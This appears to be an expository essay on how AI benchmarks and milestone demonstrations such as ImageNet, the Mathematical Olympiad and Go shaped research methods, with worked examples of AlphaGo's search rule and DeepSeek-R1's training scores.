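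### ImageNet

The most famous use of the method is the ImageNet contest, whose rules Baidu broke. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) describes how a group centred on Stanford University built it. An earlier yearly contest had offered 19,737 photographs of 20 kinds of object. The first ImageNet contest, in 2010, had 1,461,406 photographs in 1,000 categories, which the organisers could only label by paying large numbers of people over the internet. A program may make five guesses for each photograph, and it makes an error if none of them matches the single official label. From 2011 the organisers kept the labels of the test photographs secret, and teams sent their guesses to a server for scoring.

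The table shows the error rate of the best entry for each year. The 2012 figure is for the best entry without extra training data. The figures come from Russakovsky and colleagues and from the textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026).

| Year | Best entry | Error |
|---|---|---|
| 2010 | Hand-designed features | 28.2% |
| 2011 | Hand-designed features | 25.8% |
| 2012 | AlexNet | 16.4% |
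| 2014 | GoogLeNet | 6.7% |
| 2015 | ResNet | 3.57% |
| 2017 | SENet | 2.25% |

Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton built AlexNet at the University of Toronto. Their network slid small filters across each picture and learned from the training photographs which patterns the filters should detect. It had 60 million adjustable numbers, and they trained it on two graphics cards for about a week. With some extra training photographs, it reached an error rate of 15.3%.

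The other scores on the official results page, ImageNet (2012), show how far ahead this was. The runner-up, a group in Tokyo, had an error rate of 26.2%. Oxford had 27.0%, a team from Xerox and the French institute INRIA 27.1%, and Amsterdam 29.6%. All of them described each picture with hand-designed features, such as the pattern of edges around a point, and then trained a fairly simple classifier on the descriptions. Several of the best vision laboratories had refined this same approach, and they finished within four percentage points of one another.

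The gap of nearly ten percentage points between AlexNet and the runner-up in 2012 is a better measure of AlexNet's advance than a comparison with the 2011 results, because the organisers had replaced 90 of the categories, adding many breeds of dog. The Xerox researchers, who had won in 2011 with an error rate of 25.8%, reported that their method had since improved, but they did worse in 2012, so the test had probably become harder.

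Other laboratories changed course quickly. Oxford is the clearest example because the same group competed before and after the change. Karen Simonyan and Andrew Zisserman were on its 2012 team, which used hand-designed features. In 2014 they entered a deep neural network that had a 7.3% error rate, close behind Google's winning entry. Networks also got deeper, from 8 layers in AlexNet to 22 in GoogLeNet and 152 in ResNet. Companies recruited the people who could build them. Google bought the Toronto team's start-up in March 2013, as the university announced in *U of T neural networks start-up acquired by Google* (2013), and Facebook hired another pioneer, Yann LeCun, the same year. After Google bought DeepMind in 2014, Yoshua Bengio of the University of Montreal told MIT Technology Review that there were only about 50 deep learning experts worldwide and that about a dozen worked at DeepMind.

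The move to deep learning had partly begun before the contest. Google had started a deep learning group in 2011, and neural networks were beginning to win on other image and language datasets. Laboratories would probably have taken up deep learning within a few years anyway. But a research group that has spent a decade on hand-designed features has good reasons to doubt a rival's claims, and probably nothing else would have persuaded the Oxford group as quickly as losing by ten points on photographs that neither team had seen.

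The winning method predated the contest, however. Koch and Peterson note that AlexNet had nearly the same design as a network that LeCun built in 1989, but was thousands of times larger. Neural networks won few contests for most of the years between the two, and the University of Toronto's announcement credited Hinton's success to "roots in basic research". ImageNet supplied enough photographs to train a large network and an audience that had to accept the result.

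### Donoho's and Hardt's defences

Donoho says the "secret sauce" of machine learning is the common task framework combined with a culture that values prediction over explanation. He argues that the fields where machine learning has succeeded are essentially those that used the framework systematically, including translation, fingerprint recognition and reading printed text. In his view, a single score lets many researchers compete, makes judging quick and unemotional, and leaves the winner with a program that has already passed a test on new data and is nearly ready to use.

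Donoho also reports Liberman's summary of several decades of such contests. Error rates fall by a fixed percentage each year, towards a floor that depends on the task and the data, and most of the reduction comes from small improvements. ImageNet fits this pattern only loosely. The winning error rate fell by an average of about 30% a year from 2010 to 2017, but by 9% in the first year and 36% in the second.

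The match between successful fields and common tasks is weaker evidence that shared tests produce progress than it looks. Sponsors set common tasks where clear right answers exist and can be collected in bulk, and machine learning might have done well on those problems without any contest. The 1988 speech results and Oxford's change of method are more persuasive, because in both cases a score led researchers to switch methods.

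Donoho (2023) later narrows the claim in *Data Science at the Singularity*, arguing that a contest speeds up a field only when competitors also share their data and code, so that anyone can rerun a winning program within minutes and start altering it. Others then copy and adjust each record-setting program. Netflix's million-dollar contest for better film recommendations lacked shared code, so most people could not build directly on the leaders' work. Donoho believes that AI could not have advanced as it did within a decade without the combination of contests, shared data and shared code. If he is right, a company that announces a record score but keeps its program private gets the publicity of a shared test while contributing little to the process that made such tests useful.

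In *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Moritz Hardt of the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems in Germany calls benchmarks "the mistake that made machine learning." Statisticians teach that a test set should be locked away, but machine learning researchers put theirs on the internet and scored themselves as often as they liked. Although ImageNet's contest labels stayed secret, most later papers reported scores on a second set of its photographs, whose labels anyone could download. Years of this should have made the scores worthless, since some models will score well by chance if enough are tried, but the benchmarks still worked.

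A 2019 experiment by Benjamin Recht and colleagues suggests that gains on ImageNet reflected real improvement. They collected new test photographs, following the original procedure as closely as they could, and ran a wide range of existing programs on them. Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points, so the published scores had overstated how well the programs handled new photographs. But the programs that did best on the old photographs generally did best on the new ones too. If researchers had merely been fitting their programs to the old test, the newest programs should have lost their lead.

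A benchmark can therefore rank programs correctly even when its scores are wrong. In *Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Hardt's group describes its finding that organisers whose labellers make mistakes should collect one label for each of many photographs instead of several labels for each of a few. Wrong labels lower every program's score, but the extra photographs make the ranking more certain. The group also studied a popular way to replace tests that are no longer useful, in which people keep adding examples that the current best program gets wrong, and proved that progress on such a test can stall after a few rounds.

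In 1987 DARPA needed only to rank systems, but a milestone demonstration's claim to match human beings depends on the score itself. *Introduction to Computer Vision* puts human error on ImageNet at about 5%, so ResNet's 3.57% became known as superhuman. Russakovsky and colleagues got the human figure from one trained person who labelled 1,500 photographs. A second person, who labelled 258, had a 12% error rate.

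Hardt concedes more to the critics than Donoho does. He accepts that benchmarks spread social biases, depend on badly paid labelling and give large companies an advantage. He thinks the case against them is clear and the scientific case for them still needs to be made.

### The charge of monoculture

Koch and Peterson agree that benchmarking gave AI its most rapid progress, but they also hold it partly responsible for a "monoculture" in which nearly everyone works on ever-larger deep learning models. They interviewed 45 people from universities, companies and government, read archives, and analysed 90,000 papers from 14 leading venues between 1993 and 2018. They searched the papers for keywords from five approaches to AI, then used a statistical method to estimate how fast papers on each approach were appearing and when that rate changed.

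The number of papers on neural networks rose sharply in 2013. Papers on other approaches kept appearing at about the same rate, but their share shrank because the field as a whole grew very fast. This break in the trend the year after AlexNet is strong evidence that research agendas changed then. It does not show how much of the change was due to the ImageNet contest, since cheap graphics cards and large datasets became available to everyone at about the same time.

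According to the interviews, papers in the 1980s and 1990s often included a learning curve, a graph of accuracy against the number of training examples, which showed when a program learned well from little data. When tables of final scores replaced these graphs, readers could no longer see that advantage. The newest version of the paper, retitled *The Social Structure of Scientific Evaluation*, adds that deep learning has in turn strengthened benchmarking, because large networks are so opaque that reviewers have little else to judge them by.

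Koch, Denton, Hanna and Foster (2021) measured narrowing by tracing which datasets researchers used between 2015 and 2020. Koch explains the work in an AIhub interview, *The life of a dataset in machine learning research* (2022). For each task they calculated a Gini coefficient, which is zero when researchers use every dataset equally and approaches one when nearly all of them use the same one. Concentration rose in most areas, with language research an exception, and datasets from about twelve institutions accounted for half or more of all use. Shared tests require some concentration, since researchers cannot compare results from different datasets. The small number of institutions is more worrying, because the institutions that build the datasets decide what other researchers will try to improve.

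*A Narrowing of AI Research?* (Klinger, Mateos-Garcia and Stathoulopoulos, 2020) used the text of AI preprints to measure the diversity of their topics, and found that it had stopped growing in recent years. Papers with authors from companies covered a narrower range of topics than papers from universities, tended to use methods that need a lot of data and computing power, and received more citations. Stagnation is milder than "monoculture" suggests, and the study does not test whether benchmarks caused the stagnation.

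### Whether narrowing was the price of success

A defender of shared tests can answer that a field ought to narrow when it finds something that works. Before 1987 AI was diverse, with separate schools led by McCarthy, by Minsky, and by Newell and Simon, each with its own idea of intelligence. McCarthy complained that they had "separate empires" and seldom talked. Without a common test, none of them could show that another was wrong. LeCun makes the same point about theory. He says that researchers who stay with a method because they understand it mathematically, when another works better, are like someone who looks for lost keys under a street light after dropping them elsewhere. Koch and Peterson themselves say that the best argument for the monoculture is that it has brought AI closer to its founders' dream of general intelligence. Their history stops in 2021, the year before the same narrow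 programme produced ChatGPT.

Computer vision was already narrow before AlexNet won the ImageNet contest in 2012. Nearly every leading team used the same hand-designed features, and the contest let three outsiders overturn that consensus with one set of results. Researchers also used a variety of methods during the first twenty-five years of benchmarking. Koch and Peterson describe decision trees, Bayesian networks and support vector machines each being popular for a time. Research converged on one method only when that method turned out to improve reliably with more data and computing power, and companies could afford both.

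Donoho, however, undermines this reply, even though he also defends shared tests. He argues that other designs that were easier to explain and needed much less computing power could have matched AlexNet's 2012 score. He thinks that if someone had entered one of them, it might have attracted the thousands of hires and billions of dollars that went to deep learning. On this view, shared tests reliably produce progress, but the field narrows onto the first winning method, which depends on who happened to enter that year and may not be the best.

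That goes further than the evidence. Matching AlexNet in hindsight is easier than reducing the error rate to ResNet's 3.57%, and nobody has shown what a rival approach would have achieved with the same investment. Koch and Peterson think that other methods could not exploit graphics cards and large datasets to the same extent. But nobody can run the experiment now, which is a drawback of narrowing the research to one approach.

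The objection has also become stronger since 2012 because competing has become more expensive, and a shared test corrects a mistaken consensus only if someone outside the consensus can afford to enter. Krizhevsky needed two graphics cards and a week to beat the other entrants. François Chollet, a leading AI researcher and a critic of relying on scale, told Koch and Peterson that the large companies had moved from $1 million training runs to $100 million ones.

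### When a competitor pays for the test

The common task method also needs a referee with no stake in the result, and good tests have become expensive enough to put the referee's independence at risk. In November 2024 the research organisation Epoch AI released FrontierMath, a collection of very hard, unpublished mathematics problems commissioned from more than sixty mathematicians. The best models solved under 2% of them. On 20 December OpenAI announced that its new model, o3, had scored about 25%. Epoch AI disclosed that OpenAI had paid for the work only after this announcement, in a revised version of its paper.

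Many of the mathematicians who contributed problems had not known that OpenAI was involved. In January 2025 Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch AI explained that the contract had barred Epoch AI from naming OpenAI until around the launch of o3, and said that it should have negotiated harder for the right to tell contributors. OpenAI also had access to most of the problems and their solutions, and had verbally agreed not to train models on them. Epoch AI then clarified that OpenAI owned the 300 problems it had commissioned, and that OpenAI would receive only the questions for a set of 50.

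No evidence has appeared that OpenAI trained on the problems, and Epoch AI's lead mathematician, Elliot Glazer, said he believed the score was genuine. But the public version of o3 scored only about 10% when Epoch AI tested it in April 2025. The gap could be innocent, since OpenAI may have given the model more computing power in December, the public model differed from the announced one, and the set of problems had changed. Outsiders could not tell whether these differences or something improper explained the gap, and hidden test sets are meant to remove that kind of doubt.

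DARPA had also paid for its tests, but it had no program of its own in the contest and wanted to know which program was best, whereas OpenAI wanted a particular answer. *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Culture* (2026), a study of the benchmarks that AI companies choose to highlight, concludes that these benchmarks serve market positioning more than scientific measurement. Many are presented as tests of general reasoning but consist mostly of science and mathematics questions.

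*Benchmarking Is Broken*, a 2025 position paper, proposes a single testing system with continuous quality control, and likens this oversight to that of credit-rating agencies such as Moody's. The comparison is awkward because Moody's earns much of its income from the issuers whose bonds it rates, and before the 2008 crash it gave its highest rating to many mortgage bonds that later failed.

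## The view that demonstrations only display what other forces produced: Olympiad mathematics

One view is that AI companies would have done much the same work without public tests, because computing power, data and paying customers set their research agendas. On this view, a landmark only lets outsiders see how far the work has got, whereas critics and defenders of the tests both assume that they change what researchers do. The roboticist Hans Moravec, in a passage quoted by Science Media Centre Spain, compared computer performance to a flood rising slowly over a landscape of human skills, with arithmetic in the lowlands, chess and theorem proving on the slopes, and social interaction among the peaks. If Moravec was right, milestone demonstrations measure the rise in performance, which would be just as fast without them.

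The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), a yearly contest for school students, is a good test of this view. In six years, AI systems went from having no chance at it to scoring full marks, and their makers changed methods during that time. Students get six problems, three on each of two days, and have four and a half hours per day. They must answer each problem with a written proof, worth up to seven points, for a maximum total of 42.

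### The plan to win with Lean

In 2019 a group that included Daniel Selsam of Microsoft Research announced the IMO Grand Challenge, which was to build an AI system that could win a gold medal. The group also committed itself to a method. A competing program would have to receive each problem and answer it in Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks every step of a proof.

Someone proving in English that the sum of two even numbers is even might write that this is obvious. A proof in Lean must include the detail that if the numbers are 2*k* and 2*m*, their sum is 2(*k* + *m*), which is twice a whole number. Lean then accepts or rejects the proof, so nobody has to argue about how many marks it should get.

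Quanta Magazine's *At the Math Olympiad, Computers Prepare to Go for the Gold* describes the plan, in which mathematicians would write out past solutions in Lean, the team would extract the strategies behind them, and a program would learn to search among strategies as chess and Go programs search among moves. This was a long way off in 2020. Leonardo de Moura, who created Lean, said that if it entered that year's contest "we'd probably get a zero".

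In November 2023 XTX Markets, a London trading firm, announced the AIMO Prize, a $10 million fund including $5 million for the first AI model to reach gold-medal standard. The winner had to share the model publicly, which ruled out the private models that reached that standard in 2025.

### From silver to full marks

Google DeepMind's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024) describes two specialised systems that together solved four of the six problems in July 2024, scoring one point below the gold-medal threshold. AlphaGeometry 2, which pairs a language model with a program that deduces geometric facts, solved the geometry problem within 19 seconds of receiving it in formal notation. AlphaProof solved three others, including the hardest, which only five students solved.

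To train AlphaProof, the team first had a version of Gemini, Google's general language model, translate about a million problems into Lean. AlphaProof then searched for a proof or disproof of each, and Lean checked the results with perfect reliability. Every verified proof went back into training, so the system could attempt harder problems. The reinforcement learning algorithm came from AlphaZero, DeepMind's self-taught player of chess and Go. Hubert, Mehta and colleagues later published the method in *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (2025).

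People still had to translate the contest problems into Lean by hand, and the systems took up to three days on some of them. Scientific American reported that the mathematician Timothy Gowers, who helped mark the solutions, expected these times to fall as efficiency improved.

A year later OpenAI and Google DeepMind each scored 35 points, exactly the gold threshold, by solving the same five problems. Both used general language models that read the problems and wrote their proofs in English. According to Scientific American's *Can Writing Math Proofs Teach AI to Reason Like Humans?* (2025), OpenAI's experimental model worked in two 4.5-hour sessions without the internet or mathematical software. Luong and Lockhart (2025) report in *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard* that Google's model had the same time limit and explored several possible solutions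 in parallel.

The switch to English made proofs harder to check. A program can verify with certainty whether a Lean proof is right, but a proof in English may have a gap that only a careful reader notices. The OpenAI team therefore had to make reinforcement learning work on answers that are hard to check. It has not explained in detail how it did so, but it has said that it also let the model think for far longer and ran many lines of reasoning in parallel.

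In July 2026 two Chinese companies announced that their AI systems had scored full marks at the mathematics Olympiad. RedNote, a social media company also known as Xiaohongshu, entered a language model called dots-note-3.0. Chen (2026), in *RedNote’s AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad*, describes it as the lightest of a family of three. Huawei reported the same score for its system, Celia. According to AFP's *AI catches up with humans to score 100 at top maths contest*, companies received the problems only after the students had sat the exam, and had to submit answers within a set time. Seven of the 666 students got full marks.

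| Year | System | Score | Time | Method | Graders |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 (Google DeepMind) | 28 | Seconds to three days per problem | Specialised systems, problems translated by hand | Two eminent mathematicians |
| 2025 | Experimental model (OpenAI) | 35 | Two sessions of 4.5 hours | General language model | Three former medallists hired by OpenAI |
| 2025 | Gemini Deep Think (Google DeepMind) | 35 | Two sessions of 4.5 hours | General language model with extra mathematical training | IMO coordinators |
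| 2026 | dots-note-3.0 (RedNote) | 42 | Limit set by organisers | Language model | IMO organisers |

By then full marks no longer required a special project. AFP reports that Deedy Das, an American investor, gave the 2026 problems to systems from OpenAI, Anthropic, Moonshot AI and Axiom Math, and that all four scored 42. *DeepSeek wins IMO gold on 12 cents*, a test by the coding-assistant company Cline, reported costs as well as scores. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 42 for $3.23, and the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Flash scored 30, one point above the gold threshold, for 12 cents. These unofficial scores are rough. Moonshot's Kimi K3 got 42 from Das and 35 from Cline, so a margin of one point means little. But even with a generous allowance for lenient marking, DeepSeek's very cheap model was far above the median student, who scored 16.

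### Signs that general methods were already coming

The Grand Challenge did not keep laboratories working in Lean, which it should have done if famous contests determined methods. DeepMind did use Lean at first, but its 2024 announcement also mentions a second system, built on Gemini, that needed no translation into a formal language. The team had tried it on that year's problems, and the results "showed great promise". Thang Luong, who led that work, later led the 2025 project. DeepMind was thus already pursuing the general approach before anyone had won gold with it. Selsam also left the Lean project and later joined OpenAI to work on training its general language models.

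OpenAI's account fits the same pattern. In Sequoia Capital's podcast interview *OpenAI’s IMO Team on Why Models Are Finally Solving Elite-Level Math*, Alex Wei says the ideas had started coming together about six months earlier, while the final push for the contest lasted only a couple of months. The core team of Wei, Sheryl Hsu and Noam Brown relied on colleagues who had trained the underlying model and on the infrastructure that OpenAI used for its products. Hsu says "there's nothing that's very bespoke to IMO here". Brown and Wei had both spent years on game-playing systems, and Brown says AI was moving so fast that building another single-task system no longer seemed a good use of time.

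The start-up Harmonic also solved the same five problems in 2025, using a model that writes formal proofs, as AlphaProof did. Three companies therefore reached the same result in the same month by two different methods, and the most likely explanation is something they had in common, such as better language models and more computing power.

Reuters' *Google clinches milestone gold at global math competition* (2025) presented the golds as a sign of a breakthrough. Epoch AI, the maker of FrontierMath, disagreed in *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025), using difficulty ratings by Evan Chen, a coach of the US team. Chen gave the five problems that the models solved ratings between 5 and 25, and gave the sixth, which he calls "brutal", a 50. Google had already announced in May that Deep Think had solved a problem rated 30 from the American national contest. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which anyone could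 use before the Olympiad, solved the problem rated 25 in one of four attempts and came close on two others. Epoch AI saw the experimental models' real advance as reliability, since they had one submission each and left no gaps in five proofs.

In *Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline*, Huang and Yang come close to testing what would have happened without the private projects. They had each of three publicly available models write a proof, look for errors in it and revise it. This procedure solved five of the six problems with each model. The task was easier for them than for OpenAI in June, because they already knew that gold was possible and designed their prompts after the contest. Still, the ability was evidently present in commercial models.

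The case has weak points. Google's model was less general than its description suggests, because the team trained it further on theorem-proving data and gave it a collection of good solutions and hints on how to approach IMO problems. Language models had also not clearly overtaken the specialised systems. The hardest problem AlphaProof solved in 2024 had a difficulty rating of 40, well above that of any problem the language models solved in 2025, and the language models' higher total was partly due to an easier set of problems.

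The evidence from DeepMind's 2024 announcement is also less clear than it first appears, because the announcement describes the English-language system as "part of our IMO work". The general method may have been coming anyway, but the Olympiad project helped support its development at DeepMind.

### A mad dash

By the OpenAI researchers' account, the contest also played a larger role than the flood comparison suggests. Wei told Scientific American that the team "wanted to make a mad dash" once gold seemed possible. Hsu, who had competed in mathematics as a student, found it inspiring to push for this particular contest. The goal of winning gold long predated that push. Sonya Huang of Sequoia Capital, an investor in OpenAI, remembers it on the slides when chief executive Sam Altman pitched the company in 2021. In Wei's first week at OpenAI, Brown asked when a model would win IMO gold.

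Google DeepMind researchers assembled hundreds of Olympiad-level problems to guide their work and said these problems played a crucial part in the 2025 result. When a team chooses methods by their scores on such problems, the contest shapes its research, even if the methods prove useful elsewhere.

OpenAI's staff give reasons for choosing mathematics that have little to do with medals. In The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers explain why math is the road to AGI*, Sébastien Bubeck argues that a proof demands long, consistent reasoning that a single mistake ruins, so a system that can write proofs must be able to find and correct its own errors. Mathematical problems are also clearly stated, and people can agree on whether an answer is right. Wei calls mathematics a "very good proving ground" because people would disagree far more about the quality of a poem. Bubeck expects the training methods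 to carry over to biology and materials science.

Shannon chose chess for similar reasons in 1950. Bubeck's argument is stronger than Shannon's because proofs have a use outside the contest. But a company that measures its progress towards general intelligence by mathematics will also put researchers on mathematics that few customers have asked for. OpenAI had a team called MathGen before the dash began. A supporter of the flood view can reply that mathematics attracts AI companies because its answers are easy to check, a technical reason unrelated to publicity. That explains why they train models on mathematics but hardly explains the hurry to be ready in July.

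The companies then quarrelled over when to announce. The organisers had asked them to wait until 28 July, according to *OpenAI jumps gun on International Math Olympiad gold medal announcement*. OpenAI announced its result on Saturday 19 July, and Brown said an organiser had asked the company only to wait until after the closing ceremony, which it had done. Google DeepMind followed on the Monday, saying it now had permission. Demis Hassabis, its chief executive, said it had held back out of respect for the organisers and the students. The programmer Simon Willison observed that OpenAI had by then won the contest for publicity.

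Luong also objected that nobody could claim a medal without using the IMO's official marking scheme, and that losing one point would have turned OpenAI's gold into silver. But *IMO 2025* (2025), a blog post by an attendee, calls claims of "official" grading misrepresentations at best, because consulting a few graders is different from a process that all the officials endorse. The post also complains that the companies took press coverage away from the students. *A brief perspective from an IMO coordinator* confirms that no formal rules governed AI entries that year, although the IMO's president publicly confirmed Google's score.

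A company that regarded the gold as a by-product of other work would have had little scientific reason to care about two days, though it might still have cared about the headlines. The quarrel is therefore good evidence that the companies wanted credit for the result, but only weak evidence that wanting credit had changed their research.

### Low cost and small influence are different claims

The cost of staging a demonstration is separate from its effect on what others do next. People who hold that landmarks merely display progress often confuse the two when they argue from how little effort a landmark took. AlexNet was cheap to train, yet leading vision laboratories changed their methods after it won. Deep Blue cost IBM millions, but most AI researchers had already lost interest in chess.

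OpenAI's team of three is the best evidence that an Olympiad gold took few resources, but it reflects only the last stage of the work, leaving out the computing power and the years spent on the underlying model. Google's announcement names more than thirty leads and key contributors, along with about fifty experts who supplied data and evaluations. Scientific American's *AI Took on the Math Olympiad—But Mathematicians Aren’t Impressed* points out that a company can have its model write many solutions and submit only the best, and that the IMO could not check the methods or the amount of computing power. The 2025 golds required few staff for a company that already had everything else, but the total resources behind them are unknown.

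Their influence is harder to judge. Brown says colleagues at OpenAI doubted Wei's technique at first. One saw no real chance of gold and called odds of two to one against it attractive, but did not want to bet against the team. After the result, people were "obviously very excited", and the next step was to build the technique into OpenAI's other models. The gold could have redirected research on a small scale if it brought that wider adoption forward. But Brown also says opinion had begun to shift earlier, when the technique did well in internal tests, so OpenAI might have adopted it without the Olympiad.

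Outside the company, the clearest changes were in contests. Some AI companies had received invitations to compete on site at the International Olympiad in Informatics, and a committee member cited the "immense backlash" at the IMO as a warning, according to the committee's minutes (IOI, 2025). The International Olympiad in Artificial Intelligence created a separate competition for models in 2026, which IOAI's *AI Model Track* describes as a way to protect the student event. OpenAI also continued to court the mathematics contest, offering gold medallists subscriptions to its most expensive chatbot plan in July 2026, according to IMO (2026).

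None of this shows that a rival laboratory changed its research because of the 2025 golds. RedNote and Huawei entered a year later, but entering a contest with an existing model takes far less work than starting a new research programme. The models also kept improving at mathematics beyond the level of the contest. Shortly after the 2025 Olympiad, Wei called the gap between its problems and research "very intimidating", estimating that the former take 1.5 hours of human thought and the latter 1,500. Palazzolo reports in *How OpenAI Beat Math* that OpenAI later released 722 research papers with AI-created solutions to mathematical problems.

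AI companies had spent years measuring their models on competition mathematics before DeepSeek V4 Flash, a cheap general model, achieved its 12-cent gold. Brown recalls that the standard test moved from grade-school sums to a high-school contest and then to the American national olympiad in little more than a year. Cheap models may therefore be good at Olympiad problems partly because their makers had practised for contests like this one. If so, the 12-cent gold is weaker evidence than it first seems for the view that demonstrations only display what other forces produced.

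## Did the methods carry over? Go and its successors

AlphaProof, which earned most of Google DeepMind's silver-medal points at the 2024 Olympiad, learned with an algorithm the company first built for board games. If work done for one landmark is often useful elsewhere, the critics' case is much weaker. Go is the best test of this because DeepMind and its rivals have had ten years to reuse the work done on it.

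### Why the chess method fails at Go

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a 19-by-19 grid, and whoever controls more of the board at the end wins. Silver, Huang and colleagues (2016), in *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search*, give about 250 legal moves per position and 150 moves per game, compared with 35 and 80 for chess, which makes nearly 10^360 possible sequences of moves in Go. No machine could search every sequence in either game, but a chess program can stop after a few moves and count the pieces.

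Stopping the search early works badly in Go. With perfect pruning, the number of positions Deep Blue could examine in three minutes is enough to search twelve to thirteen plies ahead in chess but only eight to nine in Go. The program must then estimate who is ahead. In chess it can count pieces of different values, but in Go all stones are alike, and a stone's value depends on whether the group around it will survive, which may stay unclear for a hundred moves. Nobody had written an evaluation function for Go that worked as well as Shannon's did for chess.

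In 2006, Go programmers began using Monte Carlo tree search. The program plays many quick, partly random games from the current position to the end, counts how often each side wins, and plays more games from the moves that have done well so far. By 2015 the best such programs played like strong amateurs.

### How AlphaGo chose a move

AlphaGo kept the tree search and added two neural networks of the kind that had won the ImageNet contest. These networks processed the board as a 19-by-19 image.

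The policy network gives every legal move a probability. DeepMind first trained it to predict the moves human players made in about 30 million positions from an online Go server. It was right 57.0% of the time, compared with 44.4% for the best earlier program. A copy of the network then played against earlier versions of itself, and after each game the training made the winner's moves more likely and the loser's less likely. Without looking ahead, this copy won 85% of its games against Pachi, the strongest freely available program, which ran 100,000 simulations per move.

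The value network estimates who will win from a given position. The first attempt to train it failed because successive positions in a game are almost identical and share one result, so the network memorised games instead of learning to judge positions. To fix this, the team had AlphaGo play 30 million games against itself and took a single position from each.

The search combines the two networks. At each step down the tree, it follows the move *a* with the highest value of

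*Q*(*a*) + *c* × *P*(*a*) × √*N* / (1 + *n*(*a*))

*Q*(*a*) is the average result of simulations that began with the move, from −1 for a loss to +1 for a win. *P*(*a*) is the policy network's probability for the move, *n*(*a*) is the number of times the search has tried it, *N* is the total number of tries for all moves from that position, and *c* is a constant that DeepMind set to 5. The program adds a bonus to each move's average result, and the bonus is large for moves that the policy network gives a high probability and the search has rarely tried.

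Suppose the search has made 100 tries from a position with three possible moves. The square root of 100 is 10, so the bonus is 50 × *P* / (1 + *n*).

| Move | Probability *P* | Tries *n* | Average result *Q* | Bonus | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 62 | 0.20 | 0.48 | 0.68 |
| B | 0.35 | 34 | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.55 |
| C | 0.05 | 4 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.75 |

The search tries C, to which the policy network had given a low probability, and reaches a new position. In this example, the value network rates that position as even (0), and a quick playout from it ends in a loss (−1). AlphaGo takes the mean of the two, −0.5. This fifth try lowers C's average from 0.25 to 0.10, its bonus shrinks to 0.42, and its total falls to 0.52. The next simulation goes to A. When time runs out, the program plays the move it has tried most often.

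Silver and colleagues measured how much each part contributed. On one machine, the full program had an Elo rating of 2,890. Its rating fell to 2,416 without the value network, 2,177 without the playouts, and 1,517 with only the policy network and no search. On their scale, a gap of 230 points means the stronger side wins 79% of games.

In October 2015 AlphaGo beat Fan Hui, the European champion, 5–0. It played Lee Sedol in Seoul from 9 to 15 March 2016 and won 4–1. Its 37th move in the second game looked like a mistake to the professional commentators. Hassabis (2026), in *From games to biology and beyond*, recalls that about a hundred moves later the stone was in exactly the right place for AlphaGo, far beyond the eight or nine plies that a full-width search covers.

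### What each successor did without

DeepMind spent the next three years removing things that people had supplied.

| Program | Games | What people still supplied |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo (2016) | Go | The rules, human games and some features specific to Go |
| AlphaGo Zero (2017) | Go | The rules, and the fact that a Go board looks the same when turned or reflected |
| AlphaZero (2017) | Go, chess and shogi (Japanese chess) | The rules |
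| MuZero (2019) | The same three, and 57 Atari video games | The board or screen, the possible actions and the score |

After three days of training from random play, AlphaGo Zero won 100 games to none against the version that had played Lee. This was a surprise because human games had still helped in 2016. Silver and colleagues had found that the search worked better with the policy network trained on human moves than with a stronger copy trained further through self-play, presumably because people consider a wider range of options.

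AlphaZero used one algorithm to play three games. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017) reports that it beat Stockfish, the leading conventional chess program, while examining 80,000 positions a second to Stockfish's 70 million. The textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) calls AlphaZero the first to show that a program can be "general *and* strong", since programs written for a specific game had until then always played better.

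MuZero learned to plan without being given the rules. Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019) explain in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* that earlier planning programs required a perfect simulator, so they could not be used for most practical problems, such as controlling a robot. MuZero learns three functions: one turns the board or screen into a list of numbers, another predicts how a move would change those numbers and what it would score, and the third predicts good moves and the final result. The numbers do not have to describe the board, as long as the predictions are accurate. MuZero matched AlphaZero at all three board games and beat the best previous program at 42 of the 57 Atari games.

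The benefit of search carried over only partly from Go to Atari. MuZero played Go better the longer it searched, but in the Atari games extra search helped only slightly and stopped helping at about 100 simulations, perhaps because the learned model was less accurate there.

### Algorithms: descent and resemblance

AlphaTensor, which DeepMind published in 2022, is based on AlphaZero. Multiplying two 2-by-2 grids of numbers (matrices) by the school method takes eight multiplications, and in 1969 the mathematician Volker Strassen found a way to use seven. Applying his method twice multiplies 4-by-4 matrices in 49. DeepMind turned the search for shorter methods into a single-player game in which each move adds one multiplication, and trained a version of AlphaZero to finish in as few moves as possible. It found a method that uses 47 multiplications and works in arithmetic where the only numbers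 are 0 and 1.

AlphaProof's descent from AlphaZero is equally clear. Thomas Hubert, first author of its paper, was also one of MuZero's four main authors. In AlphaProof, a step in a Lean proof corresponds to a move in a game, and a finished proof to a win. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI developer, also combined tree search with feedback from a proof checker in *DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5* (2024), which cites the AlphaGo and AlphaZero papers. Mandhane and colleagues applied MuZero to a commercial problem, controlling the data rate in video compression, in work cited by *Demystifying MuZero Planning* (2024), a study of what the program's learned model contains.

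In all these cases a computer can try a move and find out, cheaply and with certainty, how well it did.

The link is looser for reasoning models, language models that write out a long chain of thought before they answer. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) gives the fullest public account of how a company trained one, R1-Zero. During training, the model attempts each problem 16 times, and a simple program marks the final answers. Each attempt's score is its mark minus the average mark for that problem, divided by the standard deviation of the marks. If 4 of the 16 are right, each right attempt scores +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58, and the training makes the words in the right attempts more likely. R1-Zero's accuracy on an American high-school mathematics contest rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training.

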